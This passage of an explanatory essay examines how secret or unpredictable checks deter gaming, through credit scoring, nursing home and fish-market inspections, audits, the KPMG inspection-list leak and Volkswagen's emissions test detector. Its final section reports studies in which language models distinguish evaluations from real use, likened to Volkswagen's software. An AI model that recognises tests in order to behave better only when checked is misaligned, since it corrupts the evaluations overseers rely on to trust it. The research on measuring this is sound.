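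Now suppose the bank keeps the pass mark at 60 but hides it, and applicants guess from their friends' experience that it is 58. Someone with an honest score of 52 raises it to 58, and someone with 59 does nothing. The bank rejects both, along with every other good borrower whose honest score is below 60. If applicants guess 62 instead, the bank loses only those with honest scores between 50 and 52, who think the mark is out of reach. A small error in applicants' guesses can therefore produce a much larger error in the bank's decisions.

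Hiding the pass mark causes a problem because the bank set the mark by predicting how applicants would respond to it. Applicants who can't see the mark respond to their guesses about it, which the bank doesn't know.

Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the bank's error rate the price of opacity. They prove that it is positive whenever

share of applicants whose outcome changes > 2 × error rate of the published rule.

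Everyone whose outcome changes would have got a loan under the published rule but is refused one under the hidden rule. Some of these refusals may correct mistakes, but no more than the published rule made. If that rule was wrong about 5 per cent of applicants and secrecy changes the outcome for 12 per cent, at most 5 per cent are corrections and at least 7 per cent are new mistakes. The bank's error rate therefore rises by at least 2 percentage points.

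They also simulated applicants' behaviour using 20,222 records from Prosper, an American lending website. When each applicant could learn from only a few other people's results, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. Even when each applicant had seen 4,096 results, the increase was about 4 points.

This argument applies to a bank that hides the same rule it would have published. If the bank in the example knew that applicants were aiming for 58, it could lower the pass mark to 58 and avoid most of the damage. Ghalme and colleagues also give cases in which secrecy reduces errors. But repeating the decision doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models a long series of decisions in which people respond to an average of past rules, and finds that hiding the current rule can multiply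 the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes.

The Norwegian tax authority could keep its audit threshold secret without this problem. An honest taxpayer doesn't need to know the threshold, because the right thing to do is the same whatever it is. But the bank's good borrowers need to know the pass mark, because the bank has raised it to allow for gaming and expects them to game too.

### Fairness to the people judged

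People may reasonably object to being judged by rules they can't see. A rejected applicant doesn't know what to improve. Someone whose file wrongly records a missed payment may never find out that it mattered, and so have no reason to contest it. Results that people can't check are also hard to trust, and a secret rule could hide prejudice or carelessness as easily as it prevents gaming.

The loan simulations suggest that much of the harm falls on people who deserve to pass. When applicants had seen few results, the hidden rule turned down roughly half of the good borrowers whom the published rule would have approved. Ghalme and colleagues also used the website's social network to trace what individual borrowers could have learned from their contacts. One borrower would have got a loan by reporting their details honestly. But the bank had refused all but one of their contacts, which gave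 them a misleading picture of the rule. They changed their details in response, and the bank rejected them.

Secrecy favours well-connected people, who can form a better idea of the criteria. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related research in which people see only the scores of others like themselves, and groups with less access to past scores get unfair results. In Germany, members of the public donated their data to help work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. Applicants who can see such findings have an advantage.

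One reply is to publish the goal and the range of possible rules, and hide only which rule will apply. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of a firm that tells job applicants its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Applicants know what to study but can't safely skip either topic. An examiner could similarly publish a minimum and maximum weight for each topic, and a regulator could limit the gap between the two.

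In this model, cautious applicants prepare only if they can pass under every rule on the list. Adding a rule to the list never makes it easier for qualified applicants to be sure of passing, and may make it harder. The evaluator generally gets the most accurate results by revealing part of the information rather than all or none of it. The effect also depends on which part is hidden, and Hikri and Rosenfeld find that hiding only the pass mark has a limited effect, presumably because a cautious applicant will treat the top of the published range as the real mark.

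An evaluator can also disclose the rule once an assessment is over and nobody can game it. The Chinese graduates knew from the beginning that a draw would choose between two named people, and they were due to learn the result at the end of the cycle. Someone who thinks the evaluation was unfair can then at least find out who wrote it. Disclosure doesn't make later evaluations easier to game when each has a fresh draw, but a bank that explains its formula to every rejected applicant would have to keep changing it. The bank's explanation also comes too late for the first application, though it may help with the next.

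Fairness and incentives can still conflict when the evaluator chooses the rule after seeing the results. Ederer and colleagues found that letting the evaluator choose works at least as well as a coin toss in their model. A head who wants to save money will pay for whichever subject went worse, so the teacher has even more reason to balance the two. But the teacher can't tell whether the head is being thrifty or vindictive. Tossing a coin in front of the teacher provides much of the same incentive without letting the head choose.

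## Unannounced inspections and how inspected parties learn the schedule

Usually, only the date of an unannounced inspection is secret. American nursing homes know that state inspectors will come, and roughly what they will look for, because the inspectors follow a manual of almost 900 pages. Even the date is only partly secret. The law requires a visit at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that 74 per cent of visits came between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. A manager who remembers the last inspection can therefore relax for months afterwards without a tip-off.

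The hazard rate is a way to measure this predictability. It is the chance that an inspection comes this week, given that it hasn't come yet. If inspectors chose homes by a weekly lottery with a 1 in 52 chance for each home, the hazard rate would stay at 1.9 per cent however long ago the last visit was. For real nursing homes, it is close to zero for months after an inspection and climbs steeply from about week 35. Gandhi and colleagues found that the time since the last visit also helps to predict the next one for mines, public housing, drug factories and New York restaurants.

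### Selling banned fish in Chile

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports an experiment on inspection schedules in Chilean street markets. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a cheap and popular fish, every September while it reproduces, but many vendors sell it anyway. In 2015, the researchers arranged for the national fisheries service to inspect markets on schedules they had randomised. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a fine of about $200, roughly two weeks' earnings.

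The vendors travel in groups, called circuits, which set up in different markets on fixed days of the week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of the 106 circuits to inspections and the other 23 to none. Inspectors were to visit 39 of the 83 circuits on a fixed timetable, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at 9 a.m., and the other 44 on days that changed from week to week. Independently of the schedule, 34 circuits were to get two visits a week and 49 were to get one. The inspectors did not know that they were part of a study.

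The researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women in their forties who looked like typical customers, to find out what vendors did when no inspector was there. They visited stalls about 900 times during the month and asked for hake even if none was on display. The researchers never told the fisheries service which vendors had sold it. Inspectors recorded illegal hake at 11 per cent of the stalls they checked, about a third of the rate the shoppers found, so the inspections understated how many vendors were breaking the ban.

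### What a vendor learns from each visit

In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, vendors who are visited raise their estimate of how common inspections are, which gives them a reason to stop selling. They also learn how inspectors search. They may notice, for example, that inspectors rarely open the coolers at the back of the stall.

The vendor starts with a guess about the odds of a visit on any given day, which carries as much weight as a memory of a visits in a + b days. After n more days with Y visits, the estimate becomes

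p = (a + Y) / (a + b + n).

A vendor who starts as if they had seen one visit in 20 days, and then sees three in 15 days, will estimate the chance of a visit on any given day at 4/35, or 11.4 per cent.

As in Lazear's model of speeding, let V be the gain from breaking the rule and K the fine. Selling openly pays if V is greater than K × p. Hiding the fish costs c, because fewer customers notice it, but gives the vendor a chance g of escaping the fine during a visit. Selling hidden fish therefore pays if

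V > c + K × p × (1 − g).

The chance g rises with every visit the vendor has seen, up to a limit below 1.

Some invented figures show how more visits can lead to more cheating. Suppose hake brings in $20 a day, the fine is $200 and hiding costs $5. A vendor learns nothing useful about hiding from three visits, but after six can escape 70 per cent of the time, which is the most anyone can manage.

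| | Visits on 1 day in 5 | Visits on 2 days in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in the first 15 days | 3 | 6 |
| Vendor's estimate of the daily odds | 11.4% | 20% |
| Cheapest way to sell, with expected fine | Openly, $22.86 | Hidden, $17 |
| Sells hake after 15 days? | No | Yes |
| Cost of selling hidden hake in the long run | $17 | $29 |
| Sells hake in the long run? | Yes | No |

After 15 days, the vendor who is inspected more often has learned how to evade the inspectors. In the long run, vendors on both schedules know the true odds and hide equally well, so the only remaining difference is that those inspected more often are caught more often. In one of the researchers' simulations, frequent inspections did worse than infrequent ones between about the 12th and 24th periods and better after that.

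The long-run result depends on the assumption that hiding never works perfectly. If vendors found a hiding place that no inspector would ever check, extra visits would not deter anyone who knew about it.

### What happened in the markets

The shoppers counted hake in any form, including fish that vendors had hidden or claimed to have frozen before the ban. The estimates below compare inspected circuits with circuits that got neither inspections nor a publicity campaign about the ban. Hake availability also fell by 36 percentage points in the comparison group, so the estimates are changes beyond that decline.

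| Planned inspections | Change in stalls selling hake (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable days | −6.0 | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable days | −19.2 | 9.4 |
| Two visits a week | −7.0 | 9.5 |
| One visit a week | −16.2 | 9.0 |

Unpredictable inspections cut sales about three times as much as predictable ones, a gap that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.036). The evidence for Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's claim that frequent inspections backfired is much weaker, because the 9-point gap could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The pattern over time does fit their model, since both groups behaved similarly early in the month and the vendors inspected more often were selling more hake by the end.

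The inspectors also made fewer visits than planned. Circuits assigned to inspections got an average of 2.5 recorded visits over the month, and 31 per cent got none. A vendor who has seen only one inspection can't tell a fixed timetable from a random one. Vendors in circuits with fewer visits therefore had little chance to learn the schedule for themselves, which makes the large overall effect of predictability a little surprising.

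Vendors adapted to both the schedule and the search. When inspectors kept returning to one market, vendors tended to go on selling in the others on their circuit. In the second half of the month, each additional market inspectors had visited within a circuit was associated with a further 9-point fall in hake sales. This association is only suggestive, because the fisheries service chose the markets within each circuit partly for its own convenience.

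Some vendors kept hake in a cooler behind the board that listed their prices. Others put it on ice and claimed to have bought it in August. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors were more lenient about it. Many vendors told the shoppers that the fish they sold as frozen was really fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake than stalls with one.

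Neither trick turned up in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one. In uninspected markets closer than that, 4 per cent of vendors used one of them, so word had apparently spread. By the end of the month, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it. Part of that rise probably came from vendors who had sold hake openly and then stopped, which left those who hid or froze it as a larger share of the remaining sellers.

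These tricks would have made the inspections look more effective than they were to a regulator who checked only the displays. Inspections of all kinds reduced the share of stalls with fresh hake on display by 17.8 percentage points. When hidden and frozen fish are included, the reduction is 13 points and is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Changing the inspection days cost the fisheries service about 10 per cent more, because it needed staff on call. But Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak estimate that saving one hake cost $4.51 with unpredictable inspections, compared with $13.11 with predictable ones. The publicity campaign, which used letters, flyers and posters to ask people not to buy hake in September, cost $4.98 per fish saved. Vendors who faced only the campaign did not hide or freeze any fish. The government decided to expand the campaign, partly because vendors might have found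 new ways around the inspections.

The idea that an inspector can visit too often comes from Deniz Okat's *Deterring fraud by looking away* (2016), according to an earlier draft of *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019). In Okat's model, audits should be random even if they cost nothing, and fewer audits can deter more fraud, because people learn the weaknesses of an audit method by facing it repeatedly. This suggests that an inspector who changes the method of searching could visit more often without teaching vendors as much.

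### The quiet months in nursing homes

In 1998, GAO warned that nursing homes could conceal some problems because they could predict when inspectors would come. CMS, the federal agency in charge, then told states not to inspect a home in the same month as the year before, and to start at least 10 per cent of inspections at night, at weekends or early in the morning.

GAO's *Nursing Home Quality* reported in 2003 that about a third of the latest inspections were still predictable. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) counted an inspection as predictable if it came within 15 days of the anniversary of the home's previous inspection. By that definition, the share of predictable inspections rose from 13 per cent in 2002 to 14.5 per cent in 2005.

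The national figure of 14.5 per cent of inspections within 15 days of the anniversary is weak evidence that homes could guess the date. If states spread their visits evenly between 9 and 15 months after the last one, about 17 per cent would fall that close to the anniversary by chance. In some states, however, the share was over 50 per cent. A home gains more from knowing that inspectors will almost never come in the first nine months after a visit. CMS told GAO that it did not fund states to inspect during that period.

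Gandhi and colleagues studied how nursing homes' effort changes between inspections. They combined daily payroll records with facts about care, such as how many patients were on antipsychotic drugs, into a single index of effort. Effort stayed fairly high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to check that the home had fixed its problems. It was lowest in the middle of the cycle and rose again as the next inspection became likely.

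Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks followed the same pattern. Across the cycle, a one-standard-deviation increase in effort went with 5.4 per cent fewer deaths. Gandhi and colleagues found no change in patients' predicted survival, based on age, diagnoses and other facts recorded before admission, which suggests that homes did not produce the pattern by admitting healthier patients at certain times.

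Most homes that improve before an inspection seem to be following the calendar rather than acting on a leaked date. Their effort rises over many weeks, and it rises sooner in states that inspect more often. A leak would probably cause a sudden jump shortly before the visit. Leaks may still explain some of the improvement. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, which campaigns for patients, cites repeated anecdotal reports that homes know when inspectors are coming and bring in staff and supplies. Fines for revealing the date would not stop homes from following the calendar, because they can estimate the date without being told.

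### When the inspectors are in the building

An unannounced inspection is secret only until the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, inspects them without notice every 18 to 36 months. A visit takes a week, and AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers, notes that employees know when one is under way.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted during these visits with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. The study covered 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the surrounding weeks, according to *Surveyor observation may reduce patient mortality rates* (Becker's ASC). That is about one fewer death for every 550 patients.

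The difference was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the death rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. After adjustment, the fall was 0.38 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be very small. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in admissions or length of stay, which makes it less likely that hospitals were treating fewer patients that week.

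The improvement at these hospitals was real, since fewer of their patients died. It did not seem to come from the things inspectors concentrate on, such as hospital infections. In *Under Scrutiny*, Miller reports that the researchers suggested doctors and nurses were more vigilant because they were being watched. As in England's monitored A&E week, care improved, but inspectors saw better care than patients would get a month later.

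Nursing homes similarly add staff during inspections. Huang and Hirth found that staffing in Oklahoma homes rose by an average of 6.3 per cent. Some of the extra staff may have been there to help the inspectors, who spend about five days touring the home and interviewing residents. Either way, a count taken during an inspection will overstate the home's usual staffing.

Inspectors can reduce this problem by checking, as soon as they arrive, whatever is easiest to change. The Center for Medicare Advocacy describes a team that arrived in the middle of a Sunday night, found that staff were missing and gave the home its first citation for this. Inspectors can also check payroll records, which cover the days before the visit. Nursing home inspectors do not disguise themselves, so how people and AI systems recognise a disguised check is a separate problem.

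### When a random date is better than a fixed one

Whether random timing improves behaviour depends on how people respond to small risks. Suppose a nursing home provides no extra hours of care when there is no risk of inspection, 8 a day when the weekly risk is 2 per cent, and 10 when it is 4 per cent. The home averages 5 extra hours a day if the risk is zero for half the year and 4 per cent for the other half, but 8 if the risk is always 2 per cent. Gandhi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their data, with effort rising quickly at first and then levelling off as the risk increased.

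They used the model to simulate other schedules. In their model, the threat of inspections under the current system saves 886 lives a year compared with having no inspections. Making the dates completely unpredictable would increase the number saved by 10 per cent without adding any inspections, while perfectly regular inspections would reduce it by 12.9 per cent. These estimates come from a model fitted to the current system, not from a trial of random inspections.

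The model also predicts that 25 per cent more inspections would save 25 per cent more lives, which seems to contradict the Chilean finding that extra visits can be counterproductive. The results probably differ because nursing homes have faced the same kind of inspection for decades and have less left to learn about it, like the vendors in the long-run part of the fish example. But the nursing home model doesn't allow homes to discover new ways of fooling inspectors, so it couldn't have produced the Chilean result.

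Random inspections can deter less than predictable ones when people ignore small risks altogether, as the drivers in Lazear's model do. In the fish example, a vendor who has learned to hide hake stops selling it only if the daily chance of a visit is above 25 per cent. If inspectors can manage only a 20 per cent chance in each of two markets, they deter nobody by splitting their time, but they can stop sales in one market by always going there. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak prove that a fixed target is better in the long run when there are enough inspectors to protect one market but not both.

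Inspections also give regulators, and families choosing a home, information about each home's quality. Random dates make this information less reliable, because some homes go a long time between visits. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that unpredictable inspections would leave regulators with 2.7 per cent less information in an average week. They cite theoretical papers by Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz and by Ball and Knoepfle on this conflict between information and incentives, and conclude that theory alone can't determine whether inspections should be predictable. In nursing homes, the estimated loss of information is small compared with the gain in effort.

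The legal limit of 15 months between inspections is a more practical obstacle. If each home had a 1 in 52 chance of an inspection every week, about 28 per cent of the gaps between inspections would exceed that limit. To comply, a state has to visit any home it has missed before the deadline, which the home can anticipate. But states could still raise the risk of inspection in the early months. Even a small number of inspections in the first nine months could have a large effect, because homes' effort rises fastest with the risk of inspection when that risk is low. CMS would have to pay for these inspections, or states would have to make fewer visits later in the cycle.

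## Unpredictable procedures in financial statement audits

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor checks them so that investors and lenders can rely on them. Auditors can't examine every invoice or count the stock in every warehouse, so they test a sample, usually concentrating on large accounts and those most likely to be wrong. A manager who knows what the auditors will test can keep those items accurate and put false figures elsewhere.

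Managers have many chances to learn what the auditors will check. The same firm often audits a company for years and asks the same staff for the same kinds of document. Some of the company's accountants may have worked for the audit firm. The nursing homes, by comparison, could use only the dates of past inspections to predict the next one.

### What the rules require

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the firms that audit US public companies, states in *AS 2301* that auditors should include "an element of unpredictability" in the procedures they choose from year to year. The international equivalent is ISA 240, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The latest version, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), requires auditors to vary the nature, timing and extent of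 their tests. It applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so most calendar-year companies will first encounter it in the audit of their 2027 accounts.

Both boards give examples of what auditors can do:

- Test accounts that they would normally skip as too small or too safe.
- Change the timing of a test, or arrive without notice.
- Visit different locations from one year to the next.
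- Examine individual transactions where in earlier years they only checked whether the totals looked plausible.

Testing small items matters because a large fraud can consist of many small entries. Suppose auditors examine every invoice above $50,000 and none below it. A manager can invent 20 sales of $49,000 each and add $980,000 to revenue without the auditors examining any of them. If the auditors also pick 5 per cent of the smaller invoices at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the 20 is 64 per cent. Splitting the same amount into 100 invoices of $9,800 raises that chance to over 99 per cent. The auditors still have to recognise the invoice as false, which may be difficult. The PCAOB's *AS 2401* states that audits rarely involve authenticating documents and that auditors are not trained as experts in doing so.

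AS 2401 gives more specific advice about stock, the amount of which is easy to exaggerate. Auditors can watch a count on an unexpected date or at an unexpected location, and can count cash without warning. They can open boxes to check that they aren't empty, and look for goods stacked around a hollow centre. They can also have the company count the stock at all its locations on the same day, which makes it hard to move goods between warehouses from one count to the next, even if everyone knows the date.

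The IAASB also suggests running software over a whole set of transactions to find unusual ones. If the software examines every transaction, managers can't hide false entries by keeping them out of a sample. But its criteria are a standing secret, like the tax authorities' formulas, so managers might learn to make false entries look ordinary.

### Phar-Mor's four clean stores

Phar-Mor, a chain of discount drugstores based in Ohio, opened its first store in 1982 and had more than 300 by 1992. Its president, Mickey Monus, tried to undersell Wal-Mart and lost money doing it. According to Patrick Finn, the chief financial officer, Monus crossed out the disappointing figures in internal reports and wrote in better ones. Finn and other accountants then kept the real losses in a second set of books. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, put the total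 overstatement of income from 1987 to 1991 at $290 million.

Phar-Mor's accountants hid much of this by exaggerating the value of the stock. The television documentary *How to Steal $500 Million* (Gilmore, Judge and Solman, 1994) explains how the accountants dealt with an early loss of $12 million. They divided it among 129 stores, which came to only about $93,000 each. The auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, checked the stock at four stores and reportedly told Phar-Mor months in advance which four.

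*Ghost Goods* (Journal of Accountancy, 2001) gives the same account and adds that managers fully stocked the four stores and put the false increases in the others. It gives the total as 300 stores, probably because it used the chain's later size. The appeal ruling in *U.S. v. Monus* (Kennedy, 1998) supports the central point. Judge Kennedy wrote that the hidden losses had reached $38.5 million by June 1990 and that, to conceal them, Monus and Finn added $200,000 to the stock of each store that they "knew would not be audited". The ruling doesn't explain how they knew.

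Keeping the choice of stores secret would have made the fraud much riskier, even with only four visits. The table assumes that Phar-Mor had to hide $12 million among 129 stores and that the auditors picked four at random.

| Stores with false stock | False stock per store | Chance that all four visits miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | $96,000 | 1 in 11 million |
| 64 | $187,500 | 6% |
| 13 | $923,000 | 65% |

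With advance notice, managers could spread the false stock over 125 stores and be sure that the auditors would visit none of them. If the four visits had been secret, the managers' best chance would have been to put all the false stock in a few stores. But an extra $923,000 in one drugstore is much easier to notice when comparing it with the others, so secret visits would also have made that comparison more effective.

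Surprise visits would not have revealed every part of the fraud. In one of the documentary's examples, Phar-Mor valued six-packs of Coke at $2.30 when they may have sold for $1.98. An auditor who counted the six-packs would have found the right number, but would have had to check the price against other records to discover that it was false. Gilmore and colleagues report that Coopers accepted the stock figures even though Finn couldn't support them with documents.

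Investors sued Coopers, and a jury found that it had been reckless. When the firm challenged the verdict, the judge threw out claims based on the accounts for 1984 to 1986 but upheld most of the rest (Ziegler, 1996, *Edward J. DeBartolo Corp. v. Coopers & Lybrand*). The judge found enough evidence that Coopers would have discovered the fraud if it had followed normal auditing standards. Coopers replied in the documentary that an auditor is "a watchdog, but not a bloodhound", and that it is very hard to get past senior managers who set out to deceive. This is a reasonable point about audits in general, but a poor reason for telling those managers where the auditors will look.

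American auditors have had an explicit duty to be unpredictable since at least the PCAOB's *Consideration of Fraud in a Financial Statement Audit*, which took effect for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2002. The Phar-Mor fraud had come to light ten years earlier.

### Why auditors may still be predictable

Unannounced visits cost more than scheduled ones. A store that expects the auditors can have its records ready and enough staff on hand to count, but auditors who arrive unannounced on a busy Saturday may spend half the day waiting. Gilmore and colleagues say that Coopers had won the Phar-Mor account with a very low bid and wanted to limit its costs. Chile's fisheries service also paid more to keep its inspection days unpredictable, but unlike an audit firm, it didn't have to compete on price for the work.

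The auditor's relationship with the client also discourages surprise procedures. Companies pay their auditors and can replace them. An unannounced visit may suggest that the auditor suspects the managers of fraud, when most managers have done nothing wrong. An audit partner who expects to find nothing has little reason to annoy a client with a surprise visit.

Familiar procedures are also convenient, because junior staff can follow last year's file. They may work well for finding honest mistakes, since an employee who doesn't know about a mistake won't try to hide it. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns auditors against concentrating on the risk of error at the expense of fraud. An auditor whose usual tests find a few errors every year could easily assume that those tests would also find fraud.

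Auditors who go to work for a client can bring knowledge of those tests with them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Phar-Mor Inc*, two of the Phar-Mor employees whom Coopers later sued, Jeffrey Walley and Stanley Cherelstein, had been Coopers accountants. It isn't clear that either used this experience to deceive the auditors, and Cherelstein objected to the fraud after learning about it. But the IAASB regards unpredictability as particularly important when people inside a company know the usual procedures.

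Managers can also learn the sample while the auditors are on site. *Ghost Goods* describes managers who follow the auditor around the warehouse, note which items the auditor counts, and later add false stock to the rest. A surprise visit does not prevent this if the company can still change its count sheets afterwards, so AS 2401 suggests that auditors keep copies of the sheets.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much auditors vary their work. The IAASB leaves the amount of unpredictability to professional judgment, and the PCAOB sets no minimum, so one extra test of a small account might satisfy the rule without worrying a dishonest manager. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus Journal Entries* reports that PCAOB staff continue to find many deficiencies in how auditors examine bookkeeping entries for signs of fraud. This is only indirect evidence about unpredictability, because an auditor could test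 the entries badly but unpredictably. Still, if many auditors do a specific, compulsory fraud test poorly, it would be optimistic to assume that they do well on a vaguer requirement.

### How KPMG got the inspection list

The PCAOB also inspects auditors. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and review the working papers, which record what the auditors tested and found. The choice is confidential, so a firm that wants to be sure of good results has to do all its audits properly.

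KPMG, one of the world's largest audit firms, had done badly in inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for several years when it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB. The Project On Government Oversight's article *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* recounts Sweet's later testimony about his first week at KPMG. On the second day, a senior colleague told him to remember where his paycheck came from. On the fourth day, Sweet told his new boss, Thomas Whittle, that he knew which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year and had taken documents with him. Whittle came to Sweet's office that evening and asked for the list.

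A list for one year is of little use the next, so KPMG needed new sources. Prosecutors said one was Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspections leader whom KPMG recruited in 2015. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports their claim that Holder passed on information while still at the PCAOB, then obtained more from a former colleague after joining KPMG. That colleague, Jeffrey Wada, was passed over for promotion in January 2017. According to prosecutors' account in The Accountant, an industry magazine, Wada gave Holder information about that year's inspections, calling it a "grocery list", along with his CV, and asked for help getting a job at KPMG.

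The partners involved used the information to review the selected audits again and revise the working papers. They kept the reason for these reviews within what prosecutors called a "circle of trust" and gave other partners false explanations. A second review might catch a real mistake, but only in the audits that inspectors were about to read, so it didn't help people who relied on KPMG's other audits.

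The scheme ended because a KPMG partner reported it. In 2017 Sweet told the partner that one of her audits was on the list. The partner told her supervisor, and the matter reached the firm's lawyers. The people using the leaked list had to trust one another to keep it secret, just as the PCAOB had trusted its inspectors.

KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The SEC also found that many KPMG auditors had cheated on internal training exams by sharing answers and manipulating the results.

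The criminal convictions of individuals were later thrown out. A jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a former KPMG partner, in March 2019. *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec* reports that Wada was sentenced to nine months in prison and Middendorf to a year and a day. But the fraud charges depended on the inspection list being the PCAOB's "property". After an appeal court ruled in another case that advance information about a regulator's plans was not property, the government conceded that its evidence was insufficient, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. The appeal court sent the cases back for dismissal in December 2023. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* reports that judges also threw out the convictions of Holder, Sweet, Whittle and another former partner, David Britt. Middendorf's lawyer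 said that he had never committed a crime. The dismissals did not rest on new evidence that nobody had leaked the information.

The PCAOB has since planned to choose more audits at random, partly to make inspections less predictable, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). But someone can leak a randomly chosen list as easily as any other, and an employee who wants a job at the inspected firm still has a reason to leak it.

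A regulator can make a leak less useful by waiting longer to choose which audits to inspect. If firms had to hand over sealed copies of all their working papers before anyone drew up the list, a leaked list would no longer help them alter the files. Where firms can still change their work, the regulator can at least draw up the list shortly before the visit and tell as few people as possible.

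## Telling a test apart from ordinary operation

A surprise date does little against a measured party that can change its behaviour immediately. A hospital that recognises an inspector can't retrain its nurses that afternoon, but a shopkeeper can stop cheating at once, and a computer program can change its behaviour just as quickly. For parties like these, the Surprise premise depends on whether they can tell a check from ordinary operation while it is under way.

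Suppose a garage overcharges 40 per cent of its customers. A consumer group sends 100 people who pretend to be customers, and the garage spots 90 of them and charges them correctly. It overcharges four of the other ten, so the group finds a rate of 4 per cent, a tenth of the true figure. In general,

measured misconduct = m × (1 − p × a).

Here m is the rate of misconduct in ordinary operation, p is the chance that the measured party recognises a check, and a is the share of recognised checks in which it behaves well as a result. In the example, a is 1. If a were 0.5, the group would find that the garage's misconduct rate was 22 per cent.

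The group could correct its result only if it knew very accurately how often the garage spots its testers. With a equal to 1, a measured rate of 4 per cent means a true rate of 27 per cent if the garage spots 85 per cent of them, and 80 per cent if it spots 95 per cent. Comparisons over time can also mislead. If the garage starts overcharging 60 per cent of customers but learns to spot 95 per cent of testers, the measured rate falls from 4 to 3 per cent.

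If a garage can pick out the testers, the tests also no longer deter it from cheating other customers. The mystery shoppers in Chile were useful because they looked like the vendors' usual customers.

### Volkswagen's test detector

Volkswagen built software to recognise emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested passenger cars by running them through standard driving cycles on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars. Daly and Krisher (2015) explain in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* that software in the engine computer checked the speed, steering wheel position, air pressure and other factors to detect when a car was being tested. It then turned on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

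Volkswagen's scheme began with the 2009 model year and involved about 500,000 cars in the United States and, by the company's count, 11 million worldwide. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed it, because the software was so good at recognising that test.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. A car driven on the road is in ordinary operation even when it carries measuring equipment, so the software did not turn the full controls on. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the researchers found high emissions in both older and newer models, which used different pollution controls. A single faulty part was therefore an unlikely explanation.

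A gap between laboratory and road results doesn't prove cheating, and European officials had known since 2010 that the two could differ. US regulators confronted Volkswagen with the findings in May 2014, and a recall later that year brought little improvement. Volkswagen admitted the scheme in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

A week after formally accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers to expect extra tests under conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). The EPA didn't specify the conditions, so manufacturers could not program their cars to recognise them in advance. A secret driving cycle in a laboratory would still have left some clues that the car was being tested, because the steering wheel doesn't turn on a dynamometer. The EPA also added road tests, which remove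 that clue.

The EPA already tested heavy trucks on the road. Chris Grundler, who ran its transportation office, said it had concentrated on trucks because diesel passenger cars produced far less than 1 per cent of vehicle pollution. That was a sensible use of equipment, but it meant that diesel cars were tested only in a way their software could detect.

### AI models that recognise evaluations

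Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test detector deliberately, but language models seem to acquire a similar ability through ordinary training. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish an evaluation from deployment (real use).

In one study, researchers showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, of which 333 came from real use, and asked which were tests. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

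Asking the question draws a model's attention to it, so Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They also assume that the models answer honestly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids asking by training a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. In every model, the classifier distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7.

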